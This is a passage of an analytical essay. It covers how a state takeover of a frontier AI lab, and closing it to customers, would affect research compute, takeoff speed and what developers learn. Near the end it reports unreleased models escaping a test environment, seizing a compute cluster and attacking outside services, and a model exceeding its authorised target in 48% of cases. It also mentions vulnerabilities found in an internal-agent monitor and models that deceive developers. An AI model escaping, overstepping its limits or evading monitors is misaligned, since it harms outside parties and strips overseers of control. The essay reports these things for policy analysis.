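A year later, Anthropic had 66% of its revenue left after the same costs, or about $10.8 billion, which was almost twice what its research compute cost. If the company had served no users during those six months, it would have freed at most $3 billion of compute for research and lost $16.3 billion of revenue.

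With so much unmet demand, Anthropic could have earned money from every chip it used for experiments, yet it kept about two-thirds of its compute for research and internal use. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI systems build better AI systems. If a state took over such a lab, most of its chips would already be in use for the work the state wanted.

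### The figure of less than 40%

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute claimed in Townhall in November 2026 that, "by one estimate", frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power for inference. He doesn't identify the estimate, so readers can't tell which companies or year it covers. The number is plausible, since serving users took at most 34% of Anthropic's compute in early 2026 and about 29% of OpenAI's in 2024.

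Thayer takes inference to mean using AI systems "to do something in the world", and assumes the rest of the compute goes towards AI that improves itself. But internal AI workers also run on inference, and they do much of the work he is worried about. If his figure for inference includes them, customers get even less compute than he thinks.

He also reports that Meta has pledged to use most of its compute to serve people. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued that this was one of the surest paths to safety after Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower gains in AI ability.

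The pledge's effect would depend on which chips Meta counts. In mid-2025, about half of Meta's AI compute went to the systems that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram users, according to outside estimates reported by Epoch AI. If those systems count as serving people, Meta could have kept the pledge then by giving only a small part of its frontier lab's compute to outside users. Meta has since moved towards frontier research, so the pledge may require more of the company now. A pledge that covered only the frontier lab's chips would be much stricter.

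Google's compute split is just as hard to compare with Anthropic's. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. The other half supports both Google DeepMind and older products.

Even for OpenAI and Anthropic, the usual totals may leave out some customer compute. When a business uses Claude through Amazon or OpenAI's models through Microsoft, the cloud company runs the model on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that including those chips would raise each lab's total compute by roughly 25%. If that also applied to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, users took up to 47% of the larger total and research got about 53%. But closing the models to the public would free the extra chips for Amazon or Microsoft, and a state project would get them only if it took them from those companies too.

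### The one-off gain

Suppose that a project takes over a lab and keeps the same number of chips. Its gain in research compute, k, is the new research share divided by the old one:

k = new research share / old research share

A lab that moves from 60% to 95% gains a factor of 0.95/0.60, or 1.58. The remaining 5% allows for chips that are broken or waiting to start work. That may be too low, since *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, uses an example company with 7% of its compute idle.

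| Starting point | Research share before | Gain from moving to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative lab | 60% | 1.58 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 71% | 1.33 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 1.86 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 1.44 |

Anthropic's possible gain shrank as it put more of its compute into research. If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently has, a gain of 1.44 equals about three months of growth, and the gain of 1.58 equals four months.

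A project that depended on AI workers could use the freed chips sooner than one training a bigger model. The chips already run models for customers, so they could run internal AI workers almost immediately. A large training run needs very fast connections between chips, and customer compute may be spread over many sites.

A company could also make this change for as long as its cash reserves lasted. Its managers might do so if they believed a few more months of research would produce an overwhelming lead.

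### How long the gain lasts

A state that stops serving customers gets more research compute immediately, but its total compute may then grow more slowly than a company's. That company could be a foreign rival, or the same lab if the state had left it alone.

Let the company's research compute start at 1 and multiply by g_c every year. The project starts at k and multiplies by g_a, the growth factor that its appropriations can pay for. After t years, the company has g_cᵗ and the project has k × g_aᵗ. The company catches up after T years, when

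g_cᵀ = k × g_aᵀ

Dividing both sides by g_aᵀ and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(k) / ln(g_c / g_a)

The formula applies only if the company grows faster than the project, since otherwise the company never catches up. The growth rates below are illustrative, because nobody has run such a project.

| Initial gain k | Company's growth g_c | Project's growth g_a | Time until the company catches up |
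|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 3 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| 1.58 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| 7.1, including a factor of 4.5 from merging labs | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 years |
| 1.44, Anthropic's gain in 2026 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 months |

Growth matters more than the starting level only if the takeoff lasts longer than T. With the numbers in the top row, the project would have more research compute than the company throughout a six-month takeoff, but after three years the company would have five times as much as the project.

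The company takes longer to catch up in total research, because the project's early work still counts. In the top row, the company's research compute overtakes the project's after 8 months, but its total compute used since the start doesn't match the project's until about 14 months. The project's lead therefore lasts longer than T if most progress comes from accumulated experiments, though T is the better guide if progress depends on the largest model each side can train at the time.

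Threefold annual growth for the company is realistic by recent standards. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips also become cheaper for the same performance, so OpenAI's compute has grown faster than its spending. But neither company can outgrow the chip industry for long, and a slowdown would help the project. If g_c fell to 2 while g_a stayed at 1.5, a gain of 1.58 would last 19 months instead of 8.

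The project's growth rate depends on the budgets the legislature sets after the first year. Suppose that a project starts with no chips and receives the same sum every year, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. If no chips wear out, the project's total compute grows by a factor of 2.3 in the second year, 1.7 in the third and 1.55 in the fourth. A constant budget can therefore produce fast growth at first and slow growth later.

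To keep multiplying its compute by 2.5 each year, a project would eventually need its budget to grow about 1.9-fold a year. NASA's appropriation grew that fast for only two years. Multiplying compute by 1.5 each year would require budget increases of about 15% a year, which legislators could sustain for longer. Expecting a closed project to stay ahead for several years therefore means assuming either a merger or a legislature that almost doubles the project's funding every year.

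The AI Futures Project gives 18 months as an example of how long it might take, at full speed, to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With an 8-month lead, a project that had only dropped customers would be behind after 18 months, both in current research compute and in total research compute since the start. A project that had also merged the labs would still be ahead.

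### Slowing AI by giving customers more

Several proposals would instead shift compute toward customers. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government require labs to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers. Another 25% would go to safety research that the labs had to publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause, because labs could not train new frontier models.

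Under the 70% rule, companies could keep earning money while doing less research, which most would prefer to leaving chips idle. Publication is meant to stop companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work, because any useful discovery would also reach their competitors. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5% and raise it after regulators learn how much the published work improves AI's abilities.

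Thayer proposes a similar minimum of 75% for different reasons. He wants the companies to agree to it at a second White House meeting and to use more of their systems for medicine and other public benefits. Independent evaluators, whom the companies have already agreed to admit, would check that they complied.

Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026 is less severe than the August plan. In their example, the share of compute for research that makes AI more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while customers get 51%. Companies would log every use of their chips, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Research that made AI both safer and more capable would count towards the 20%.

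Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the classification would be difficult. A company might describe ordinary research as safety work or move experiments to another firm's chips. It might also have a customer generate training data with its model and send the results back. The AI Futures Project would forbid labs to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data from their customers' use.

Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could more than double the research compute of a lab restricted to 5%, but would add less than a third to that of a lab restricted to 20%.

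Some voluntary reporting has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how a lab divides its compute as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. According to Soni, 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. Work that helped safety and ability equally was counted as ability. To reach the August plan's 25% of all compute, Anthropic would need to increase its safety research about sixfold. A lab that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

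A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as labs buy more chips. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would improve AI's abilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so a lab that had used 66% of its compute for research on those abilities would in effect drop to 10%. If its total compute tripled every year, the lab would return to its original amount of research compute after about 21 months, though it would still have much less than without the rule. Under Dean and Larsen's 20%, this would take 13 months. Both times could be shorter, because serving more customers would bring in more money for chips.

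The AI Futures Project has doubts about using a constant share for long. It expects most of the delay from such a rule to come while AI is still relatively weak, but it most wants to slow development later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI could help more with safety research. It would prefer limits based on independent estimates of each company's risk, but thinks those would take longer to prepare and be easier for a hostile government to abuse.

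Requiring a minimum amount of compute to be used for customers would not work for a state project that had no customers. The government could instead require safety research or leave chips idle, but it would be regulating itself and could return the chips to ordinary research whenever its priorities changed.

The AI Futures Project sees a similar danger in international agreements. If countries kept buying chips but used few of them to advance AI, the spare compute could cause a very fast takeoff when an agreement collapsed. If a government took over a lab that was restricted to using 5% of its compute for research and raised that share to 95%, it would multiply the lab's research compute by 19 without buying more chips. Taking over Anthropic in early 2026 would have multiplied its research compute by 1.44 at most.

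## What takeoff models imply when compute no longer depends on revenue

How much a sudden increase in research compute would speed up AI depends on what else limits progress. Economists' and forecasters' models of takeoff differ on this point, but most contain two feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms of its successors without needing more chips. In the economic loop, AI raises economic output or a company's revenue, and part of the extra money pays for more research and compute. A state project that sold nothing would weaken or break the economic loop.

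None of these models includes a legislature. Working out what they imply about public funding requires replacing revenue in their equations with a government budget. The papers mostly don't do this, so the results are inferences from the models rather than the papers' own findings.

### When the funders wake up

In 2023 Tom Davidson modelled takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn for doing them, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess is that doing all of them takes 10,000 times more effective compute than doing 20%. The model's median estimate of takeoff time is three years, according to Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that published the work.

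Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* splits growth in the largest training run into three parts:

g(effective compute) = g(spending) + g(computing power per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

Each g is a yearly growth rate. The figures on the left of the table come from an earlier forecast that Davidson built on, and those on the right are his guesses for the period after important people "wake up" to AI's value.

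| Yearly growth | Before the wake-up | After the wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 28% | 97% at first, later 22% |
| Computing power per dollar | 28% | about 25% at first, eventually up to 88% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 28% | 31% |
| Total | 84% | 153% at first |

The rates are continuous, so 84% multiplies effective compute by 2.3 (e^0.84) in a year, and 153% multiplies it by 4.6. Davidson calls his estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

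Revenue doesn't appear in the equation. The reasoning behind it, according to *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, is that better AI automates more tasks, which has more economic impact and attracts more investment. In the model, spending accelerates once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's summary of his results, equates that share with about $3 trillion of value a year. The people who have to recognize AI's potential before spending accelerates include governments and military leaders as well as the heads of technology companies.

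At the rates in the table, growing 10,000-fold takes 11 years without a wake-up and 6 years if the wake-up comes at the start of takeoff. If it comes d years after the start, the time in years is

T = 6 + 0.45d

until d reaches 11. A legislature that hesitated for two years would therefore lengthen takeoff by about eleven months, and one that never acted would lengthen it by five years. AI's own help with research would shorten all these times. Davidson's simulations put that effect at a factor of about 2.5, which brings the six years close to his median.

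Investors were already paying for an enormous build-out in August 2026, without waiting for the 6% threshold. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was then less than a twentieth of $3 trillion. Congress had not yet funded a national project. A political wake-up could still come suddenly, but so far the commercial one has come years earlier.

The six-year figure also depends on an assumption that has little to do with money, that the share of the world's chips used for one training run can grow a hundredfold. Growth in that share accounts for 75 points of the 97% growth in spending, and making more chips accounts for only 22. Once the share can't rise further, total growth falls to about 78%, slightly less than before the wake-up. By 2026 the share probably had much less room to grow. OpenAI had about a tenth of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. If it still used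 about 7% of them for final training runs, as in 2024, its largest runs took a little under 1% of the world's AI compute. Davidson considers 10% a realistic maximum, so the share could rise by a factor of about 13.

Davidson chose 22% because he expected chip production to be the limit after the wake-up, however much anyone was willing to pay. He looked at the growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the time needed to build a fab and the output of munitions in the Second World War, which mostly grew by 20 to 45% a year. Actual growth has been much faster. The world's AI compute has roughly tripled every year, though part of that comes from better chips and from factories that used to make other kinds of chips. His reasoning still applies to a state, because if factories are the limit, government money buys no more new chips than the same amount of private investment.

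If governments recognised AI's importance early and funded larger training runs, takeoff would start sooner but could be slower, because there would be less room left to scale up during it. Davidson describes the reverse case, in which a late, sudden scale-up leads to an extremely fast takeoff. When AI is already close to human ability, one large buyer takes most of a year's chip output and makes the biggest training run 100 times bigger. A government that ignored AI for years and then took over the country's data centres could have much the same effect.

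Public money could make more difference in chip research. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research leads to about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. The world spends around $80 billion a year on this research, which adds about 6% to the cumulative total, so the total is about $1.3 trillion. An extra $260 billion, one year of the NASA-sized budget, would raise that total by a fifth and multiply computing power per dollar by about 2.5. The true gain would be smaller and would take years to reach factories, because teams duplicate one another's work and experienced chip engineers are scarce. But Davidson worries that his model is too cautious because it lets research spending grow only gradually, and a large appropriation is one of the few ways spending could jump.

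### A planner with no customers

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the effects of automation on the economy, no company has to earn anything. A single "social planner" decides how much of the economy's output to invest in chips, AI research and other capital, and leaves the rest for households to consume. GATE builds on the Ramsey model, a standard account of saving, in which the planner maximises

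Σ u(Cₜ) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ, subject to Cₜ + Iₜ = Yₜ

Here Cₜ is consumption in year t, Iₜ is total investment, Yₜ is output, u is the benefit households get from consumption, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The planner invests another dollar in AI if the later consumption it makes possible is worth more than a dollar of consumption today.

Like a government with unlimited power to tax, the planner can draw on the whole economy without having to persuade customers or lenders. But Epoch AI used a planner to avoid choosing a market structure, and economics textbooks often use one to represent an ideal market. If investors compete, foresee the future correctly and keep the full benefit of what they pay for, they choose the same investments as the planner would.

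The planner is also very unlike a closed national project, because AI has value in GATE only when it does work that eventually benefits households. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid more than five times the cost of the compute that served its users, so they presumably thought Claude was worth at least that much. A planner would have closed Claude to the public only if using the same compute for research was worth even more. A government that feared a foreign rival might well think so, but GATE's objective doesn't include rivals or wars.

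GATE's optional "myopic" planner comes closer to describing private companies. Research by one company often helps others, and a company that ignores this benefit invests too little. The myopic planner also undervalues research, by an amount the user sets. Comparing it with the standard planner gives a rough idea of what public money could add if it went to neglected research and everyone could use the results. The comparison can't be used to estimate what a secret project would add, because secrecy prevents the benefits to others that justify the extra spending.

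The planner can raise the share of GDP invested in AI whenever AI becomes more useful. If a legislature instead fixes that share by law at 0.8%, the money grows only as fast as GDP. AI then has to speed up the whole economy before its own budget rises quickly, and a system that nobody outside the project is allowed to use will do little to speed up the economy.

### The two loops in one condition

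*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the software loop from the economic loop. It examines when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or chips from outside. The answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%.

| Symbol | Percentage increase in | When this rises by 1% |
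|---|---|---|
| φ | Speed of algorithmic improvement | Algorithmic efficiency already reached |
| α | Speed of algorithmic improvement | AI capability |
| γ | AI capability | Algorithmic efficiency |
| η | Output, revenue or budget | AI capability |
| t, d | AI capability | Training compute, data |
| x, k | Speed of algorithmic improvement | Compute for experiments, compute for AI workers |

With compute fixed, only the first three matter, and the condition for the software loop to sustain itself is

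φ + αγ > 1

Suppose φ is 0.4 and αγ is 0.5. If algorithms become 10% better, the people and AI systems working on them find further improvements about 9% faster. But the next 10% improvement is a 10% bigger step, so it takes slightly longer than the last one, and growth slows. If φ and αγ added up to more than 1, each step would take less time than the one before.

When Cunningham and colleagues let AI pay for its own compute and data, the condition becomes

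αγ/(1 − φ) + η(t + d) + ηγ(x + k)/(1 − φ) > 1

The first term is the software loop again. In the second term, better AI brings in money that buys training compute and data, which improve AI further. In the third term, the money buys experiments and AI workers, which speed up research. The equation assumes that φ is less than 1 and that purchases rise in proportion to income.

Every economic term in the equation contains η. Cunningham and colleagues note that if AI has no effect on output, η is zero and only the software condition remains. They also allow output to mean one company's revenue or one lab's budget, so the equation can cover a state project. For a company, η measures how much more customers and investors pay when AI improves, and for a state project, how much more money the legislature approves.

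A legislature's η need not be zero. It was high for the Manhattan Project, but it appeared negative for NASA, whose budget cuts continued after the moon landing. A project whose budget followed its results could in principle have a stronger economic loop than a company, but annual appropriations don't inherently tie budgets to results.

Progress can also continue when η is low. The condition is about whether progress accelerates without outside help, and a budget that Congress raises every year for political reasons is outside help. Those increases can produce steady, rapid improvement as long as they continue, but the project's own success doesn't make the next one larger.

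Customers may also value different abilities from those that speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work. Such a company would make rapid technical progress but earn little extra revenue, so it would depend on investors' patience. A government budget helps most in this case, because officials could keep funding progress that brought in little revenue.

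*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the more general theory behind the longer equation. It models several areas of research, such as software and chip design, in which progress in one area helps the others. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

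They test this by checking whether the dominant eigenvalue of a table of responses is greater than 1. Each entry in the invented table below gives the percentage increase in the speed named on the left.

| | 1% better algorithms | 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of algorithmic improvement | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Speed at which compute accumulates | 0.5% | 0.6% |

If algorithms and compute both grow by 1%, the speed at which each grows rises by 1.1%. This 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue, and growth accelerates because it is greater than 1. In the second row, compute accumulates faster because better AI earns more money. If the budget doesn't respond to AI's abilities, both numbers in that row become zero, the eigenvalue falls to 0.6, and growth no longer accelerates.

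In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite growth. A closed project could still automate software research, but it would probably lose much of the 5% automation elsewhere because other industries couldn't use its systems. To keep the technological loop between software and hardware, the project would need to include chip designers or give them access to its systems.

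### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the software loop by multiplying three numbers:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes the third number 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more index point raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

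The best evidence on the actual gain is weak. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in programming. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Even if it were true, the gain would be ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, which gives the software loop a strength of 0.56, a little over half of what it needs.

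This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all algorithmic progress, including improvements made after the main training run. If that estimate is right and research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the software loop would already be sustaining itself. But research inputs may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

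Cunningham and Whitfill, who helped write the paper, called its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. They added that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The paper also predicts that the benefit of each index point will rise as AI takes over more research tasks. The software loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself in 2026, but it is getting stronger.

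Compute can strengthen the loop only up to a point, because more chips let a project run more copies of its AI researchers but don't make each copy better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to models that treat the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. A government that tripled the number of AI workers might gain little if none of them could solve the remaining problems.

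### If progress needs more compute

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) names compute for experiments and data for training as two limits that could slow a software-driven takeoff. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what follows if compute is the limit that constrains progress. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

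In their model, the horizon H depends on training compute T multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is compute for experiments, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. After an adjustment period of some months, algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If a company divides its research compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, then

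growth of H = c × growth of research compute

and c doesn't change over time. OpenAI's research compute and the horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so c is close to 1.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks 50% of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. OpenAI's spending plans have changed since, so the delays are more useful than the dates.

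The same equation applies to government spending. Suppose c is 1 and AI can complete tasks lasting a working day. A project whose research compute triples every year reaches month-long tasks, which are about 20 times longer, in 2.8 years. If appropriations support growth of only 1.5-fold a year, it takes 7.5 years. Moving chips from serving customers to research raises the starting level of research compute by a factor of perhaps 1.58, as in the earlier example of a lab that stops serving the public. This saves about five months on the faster path and about 14 on the slower one, far less than the 4.7 years that slower growth adds.

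The model excludes a software-only explosion by assumption. Neither human nor AI researchers appear in its equation for algorithms, so in the model a million excellent AI scientists would add nothing to algorithmic progress without more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such explosion. In an appendix they add human researchers, and halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That version still leaves out AI researchers, whose number could grow much faster than a lab's human staff.

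One part of the theory has been tested on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while the compute varies. Models with more compute had longer horizons, and the relationship was close to the expected one. There were signs that the gains shrink at the highest levels of compute. If they do, slower compute growth would cause longer delays than the main forecast shows. But two model families aren't enough to settle whether AI researchers would one day manage with fewer experiments.

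Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that if progress still requires more compute, even small obstacles to deploying models would slow the growth of revenue and of the compute it pays for. Closing a system to the public is the largest such obstacle, and it would slow compute growth unless the government's budget grew as quickly as the lost revenue would have.

### Revenue as a measuring instrument

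The AI Futures Project's forecasting model instead uses revenue to help predict when an automated coder will arrive. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would sooner give up its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The project estimates how capable such a system must be in three ways, based on the length of tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the leading company's revenue.

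For the revenue method, in their update for the second quarter of 2026, they fit an exponential curve to past data. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The forecasters then guess how much the leading company would be earning when the automated coder arrives, and use that to estimate how capable its AI would have to be. If the company were earning $1 trillion a year, that would be about 15 times the $65 billion run rate Anthropic reached in July 2026. An increase of that size corresponds to 18 more index points, which would take a little over a year at the current pace of 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue to grow more slowly than in the past, by five to seven times a year. At sixfold growth, revenue would reach $1 trillion in about 18 months.

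The forecasters know that revenue depends on more than capability. A company can earn more by giving customers a larger share of its compute or by raising its profit margins, and both have changed as AI businesses have grown. The forecasters give more weight to programmers' speed, which they think is a clearer sign that an automated coder is near. For one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, all three methods gave roughly the same date.

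In this model, the forecasters supply a series of past and expected compute instead of deriving it from revenue, and the model calculates how people and AI systems use that compute to improve algorithms. Replacing investors with a legislature therefore affects the forecast only if the forecasters change the series. If a national project kept compute on the same path without selling anything, the forecast for the automated coder would stay the same. The 2026 update also added an explicit simulation of the leading company's training run, partly to estimate the effects of policies that restrict compute. Takeoff in the model became somewhat slower because better algorithms now take effect only after a new training run.

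The revenue method would not work for a closed project, however, because revenue would fall to zero while capability kept rising. Forecasters would have to rely on the length of tasks and the speed of programmers, and the project itself would have to supply both measurements. The published dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for late budgets or deliberate delays.

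### When funding matters and when it doesn't

Cunningham and colleagues leave the strength of the economic loop for later research, but the revenue curve allows a rough estimate. Revenue grows tenfold per 15 points, or about 15% per point, so η is about 0.15. They assume that training compute affects capability as much as better algorithms do, so t is 6.5. The loop through training compute therefore has a strength of about 1 (0.15 × 6.5).

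The table combines this estimate with the software loop's strength of 0.56. It leaves out spending on data, experiments and AI workers, so the totals in the first two rows are too low if the other assumptions hold.

| Situation | Software loop | Loop through training compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue follows capability as it has so far | 0.56 | 1.0 | 1.56 |
| Only half of that effect is real | 0.56 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
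| Government budget that ignores capability | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Same budget, but a software loop twice as strong | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |

The second row may be closest to the truth. Revenue grew partly because businesses were learning to use AI, and they might have done so even if the models had improved less. When chips are scarce, part of each extra dollar spent on them only raises their price.

With the software loop at its estimated strength in 2026, the source of money determines whether the total is above or below 1. A company could keep accelerating until it ran short of chips, while a state project with a fixed budget would slow down unless Congress gave it more money. In the last row, acceleration continues even if neither customers nor legislators provide more money. The budget then mainly affects how much compute the project starts with, which could still determine who is ahead.

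The condition doesn't cover the speed of either loop. One cycle of the commercial loop takes about one and a half to two and a half years, while a new algorithm can improve research as soon as developers have tested it and trained a model with it. If the software loop took AI from automated coding to superhuman research in a year, the commercial loop wouldn't complete even one cycle. In a ten-year takeoff it would complete at least four, and the funder's willingness to keep increasing its spending would matter a great deal.

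Secrecy could also weaken the software loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's work is. A national project that merged the main labs would keep this benefit within the project. One that worked secretly alongside them would use their ideas without sharing its own, which would help the project but slow everyone else. The paper also finds that the length of the development cycle limits progress at high speeds, and a larger budget may do little to shorten that cycle.

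A strong software loop would also change how companies behave. Davidson expects that a lab that believes it can automate its own research may prioritize improving its best model over deploying it. He thinks it would probably still sell something to earn money and attract investment. But the more such a lab can achieve with the chips it already has, the less it depends on future sales.

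## What changes when nothing has to be sold to the public

A lab that depends less on sales also has less reason to let outsiders use its best systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of whom worked or had worked at frontier labs. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

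Money was the most common reason interviewees gave for expecting public release, mentioned in ten interviews. One startup founder said that labs need to "raise another $20 billion every year" and show investors growing revenue. As reasons against release, twelve interviewees mentioned the advantage of keeping a powerful system away from competitors, and ten mentioned scarce compute. A state project would have no investors to satisfy, but it would still have rivals and a limited number of chips. The counts are only a rough guide to opinion in the field, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to talk.

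Public deployment has benefits besides revenue. Developers learn about their systems, AI spreads through the economy, and outsiders see what AI can do. A project without customers would have to get these benefits another way or go without them.

### What users teach a developer

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so people notice rare failures quickly. If each user has one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will occur more than a thousand times a week, and some of the users who encounter it will complain.

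Internal AI workers can provide a lot of this volume. If Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents each finished 20 tasks a day, they would complete 4.2 million a week, and a one-in-a-million failure would occur about four times. Developers who checked the records carefully could catch it.

But the agents' work is much less varied than the public's. If a fault appears only when a nurse asks about a child's medicine, no number of coding tasks will reveal it. Developers can have one AI system play the nurse while another answers, but both may have the same blind spot. A government has an advantage over a company here because it employs doctors, accountants, engineers and soldiers, and a state project could learn from all of them without releasing anything to the public.

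Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this kind of learning "dogfooding" in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study for the AI safety group Apollo Research. They warn that developers who rely on dogfooding may discover a system's security flaws only after something has gone wrong, when staff already depend on the system.

According to IFP, an American think tank, copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a new test around the incident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI learned of the problem without help from customers, but Hugging Face, one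 of the victims, did help by disclosing the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

Outside experts can also find problems that staff overlook. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, give the example of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Rein was a tester rather than a customer, and a closed project could invite people like him if its security rules allowed it.

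It is harder to say whether customers also push developers to make AI safer. In an online debate with readers, Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, argued that people have a selfish reason to prefer AI that does what they want. One reader replied that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the reader, had used them anyway because the models were more capable. A system that was deceiving its developers might also behave perfectly in everyday use, giving customers nothing to complain about. Davidson and Hadshar conceded some of this but doubted that a government project would do much better by default.

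Users provide training data as well as complaints. Their corrections and their choices between two answers show developers what people prefer. Internal agents can replace much of this data in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. IFP notes that progress in such fields may not carry over to messier work, where answers are harder to check.

The loss therefore depends on what the project is trying to build. If the goal is AI that does AI research, the project's own engineers are the most useful users it could have, and it loses little by closing to the public. If the goal also includes AI that is good at medicine or diplomacy, the project needs users who work in those fields.

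Sales also show which uses are worth paying for. A researcher at a frontier lab told Field and colleagues that labs have far less expertise in every field outside AI, which gives them a strong reason to trade with everyone else. A hospital or an insurer can find a use that no AI developer would think of. In a closed project, officials would have to guess at such uses and decide which deserved compute.

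### Software advances while factories wait

When a company releases a model, chip designers, equipment makers and power companies can start using it the same day, even if the developer doesn't know they exist. A closed project could give them access too, but it would have to choose them one by one.

Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design and another 12 to bring into mass production. If AI cut those times to 6 and 8 months, the total would fall from 36 months to 14.

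| Who can use the AI | Design | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the project | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| One approved chip designer | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Designers and manufacturers | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |

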